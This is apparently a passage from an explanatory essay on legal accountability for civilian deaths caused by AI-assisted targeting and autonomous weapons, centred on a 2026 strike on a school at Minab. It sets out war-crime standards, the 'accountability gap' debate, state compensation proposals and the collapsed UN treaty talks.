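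Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at military radars and it unexpectedly dives into a hospital's weather radar. The crew did not intend to attack a hospital or know that the Harpy would. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) explains that accidents like this fall outside the definitions of war crimes. An error that nobody foresaw will almost always fall outside them, because people cannot know that something will happen without foreseeing it.

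Commanders still have to take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the general duty as customary law. What is feasible depends on time and resources, so a Patriot crew in action has a lighter duty than the commanders who chose the battery's settings beforehand.

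Boothby (2026), a retired lawyer for Britain's Royal Air Force, says in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that investigators must judge planners by the information they had at the time, but that planners are also responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible, which limits ignorance as an excuse. A unit that moves a detector from desert to snow without testing it there may not know that the detector will fail, but it could have found out. Failing to take feasible precautions violates the law of war, though it is not automatically a war crime.

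### What the published analyses conclude about Minab

Lawyers have considered several ways of holding someone responsible for the strike on the school:

| Legal route | What someone would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reparation by the United States | The armed forces broke the law, for example by failing to verify the target | Getting the state to accept responsibility |
| War crime of attacking a civilian object | The attackers intended to hit a civilian building | Officers apparently believed it was military |
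| War crime of launching an indiscriminate attack | Recklessness, according to the UN mission | Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that a commander should have prevented or punished | An honest mistake by subordinates is not a war crime |
| Dereliction of duty under American military law | Someone wilfully or negligently failed to do a known duty | Tying the failure to one person |

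According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic basis for a prosecution, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the offence applies only to service members, so a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an engineer at Palantir could not be charged with it.

According to the same analysis, command responsibility is unlikely to apply because commanders must have known of a crime or consciously disregarded clear signs of one. But the Rome Statute sets that standard for civilian superiors, while military commanders can be held responsible if they should have known. Under both standards, a subordinate must first have committed a crime.

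The UN mission went further than Just Security, concluding that the United States had acted "wilfully", with the mental element of recklessness. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission based its conclusion on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the proof required at a criminal trial. The Associated Press noted that the report is not legally binding but could eventually help cases in international courts.

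A reckless person knows of an unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Kumar's *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026) gives the case for treating recklessness as enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, acknowledges that experts disagree and that the American military generally requires deliberate conduct. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military accepted that some personnel had broken the law of war but said the term "war crimes" typically applied to intentional acts.

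The word "indiscriminate" is also hard to apply to Minab. It usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, but at Minab two precise missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. The term fits only if failing to check a target counts as failing to aim at a military one. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate crime, so the mission's finding presumably rests on customary law.

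Even some lawyers critical of the war have found fault with the mission's report. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes the report's legal reasoning, although its author has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

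Marta Bo thinks intent or recklessness is much easier to infer. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she writes that the failures were so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the planners had not at least consciously accepted the risk. This inference seems too quick, because people in a hurry overlook even obvious risks, and that is negligence rather than recklessness. The obviousness of the risk is still evidence that the planners knew of it.

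The reported software alerts could determine whether a planner was negligent or reckless. A planner who wrongly assumed that Maven had checked the age of its data was probably negligent at most, while one who read a warning about this building's data and dismissed it to save time looks reckless. Much would depend on the wording and number of the alerts, because a general warning attached to half the list would be weak evidence of a problem with any one building.

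Bo also applies the duty of precaution to the software's settings, so failing to configure a targeting platform properly could itself break the law. Boothby adds that Iran appears to have broken its own duty to protect civilians by putting a school so close to a naval base, but that breach would not release the attackers from their duty to protect civilians.

### Do autonomous weapons create an accountability gap?

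Critics of autonomous weapons often say they create an "accountability gap", in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it deliberately, but no person has the required intent. Heller, a law professor who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this gap is greatly overstated. Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake has not committed a war crime either. On this view, autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they make the existing gap larger.

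Heller also argues that autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people gave them, even when nobody could have foreseen the resulting behaviour. On this view, the people who chose the rules, not the weapons, decided to kill. This identifies someone to question after an accident, but it does not show that the person had criminal intent.

Whether autonomous weapons widen the gap depends partly on how we measure it. Imagine that soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and hit civilians by mistake in ten, and courts punish two of them as reckless. Autonomous weapons then carry out another 1,000 attacks and make five such mistakes, and no one can be punished for any of them. The number of unpunished mistakes has fallen from eight to five, but the share has risen from 80 to 100 percent. People who mainly want fewer deaths will prefer the machines, while victims' families who want someone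 to answer for a particular death may not.

Bo replies that nobody could fill in those figures. Armed forces mostly use AI in combination with people, so it is increasingly hard to separate machine errors from human ones. In the strike at Barisha, for example, Maven's detection was correct, so the error was not the machine's, but the commander relied on that detection, so it was not purely human either. Bo also doubts that autonomous weapons are as accurate as their supporters expect, and notes that states have not agreed on how accurate they should be.

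Heller's comparison is therefore more useful for a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch than for software that advises a planner. Bo also objects that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, which is compatible with much of what Heller says. Heller argues that the gap is a poor reason to single out autonomous weapons, but leaves open whether to close it for everyone. Bo wants to hold people accountable for errors of the whole system, including programmers who had some control over it long before an attack.

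### Making states pay without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed compensation that does not depend on finding a guilty person. *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) argues that states should be liable when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, whether or not the attack was lawful or involved AI. A family seeking compensation would not need to find out whether a sensor failed, a specification was wrong or a planner was careless.

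States have accepted a similar rule for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars.

Governments sometimes pay for military accidents too, but usually voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. Kumar notes that voluntary payments are not intended to meet international standards for reparation.

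If compensation were compulsory, checking targets would look cheap. Airwars counted 123 children and 34 adults killed at Minab. At the Flight 655 rates, compensation for their deaths would come to about $29 million if every adult earned a wage. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each, at $100 an hour, would cost $50,000. If those checks prevented only one mistake that would have killed a single working adult, they would save six times what they cost.

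The incentive may be weaker than this suggests, since taxpayers would pay, not the commander who wanted the list by morning. A rich state might also treat the payments as the price of careless attacks, so the payments would work better alongside prosecutions than instead of them. The greatest obstacle is that the states most likely to owe money would have to agree to the rule.

### How an accident stops being unforeseen

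In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on an outdated map. The embassy had moved to that site three years earlier. Just Security cites the case to show that armed forces already knew the danger of old target data. After Belgrade, a planner could still fail to notice that a building had become a school, but could hardly call this type of mistake unforeseeable. Kumar cites Azmat Khan and Oona Hathaway, who argue that many military "mistakes" are predictable failures of the system.

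The effect of an earlier accident depends on the area of law. A taxi company sued over the first crash caused by a printed face might argue that it could not have foreseen the risk, but it could not argue this about a taxi it sold a month later without fixing the fault. Commanders who know that a detector fails in snow must consider this when deciding which precautions are feasible. In a criminal case, prosecutors would need to show that the accused knew about the earlier failures, because a widely reported accident elsewhere proves little about one officer's state of mind.

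A commander who knows the general error rate still doesn't know that a particular attack will go wrong. If one target label in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign as large as the one in Iran is virtually certain to hit some wrongly labelled sites. Under the Rome Statute, a person has the required intent about a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander could have that awareness about the campaign as a whole. But prosecutors generally have to prove a crime in a particular attack, and the label for each attack has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. Knowing the error rate is more relevant to precautions, since someone who expects wrong labels has a strong reason to look for them.

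This gives armed forces a reason to avoid thorough inquiries, because an inquiry into one accident gives lawyers evidence that they knew of the danger before the next. A duty to investigate and publish the findings helps counter that incentive. Just Security argues that such a duty already covers credible allegations like those about Minab, and Boothby says the findings should be public, subject to national security. Publication would also put other armed forces on notice, including those that use similar databases.

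### What the UN talks produced in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles. One of them is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles are not binding, and they leave open which person is responsible and what should happen when nobody was at fault.

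A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have started negotiations on a binding treaty. Halfway through, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but all 128 members had to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, describes an all-night session that ended on November 21 with a much weaker mandate. Members are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

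The members agreed only to keep talking, so they produced no new rule on who is responsible for accidents. Even a binding treaty might not have covered an accident like Minab, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably leave out decision-support systems such as Maven.
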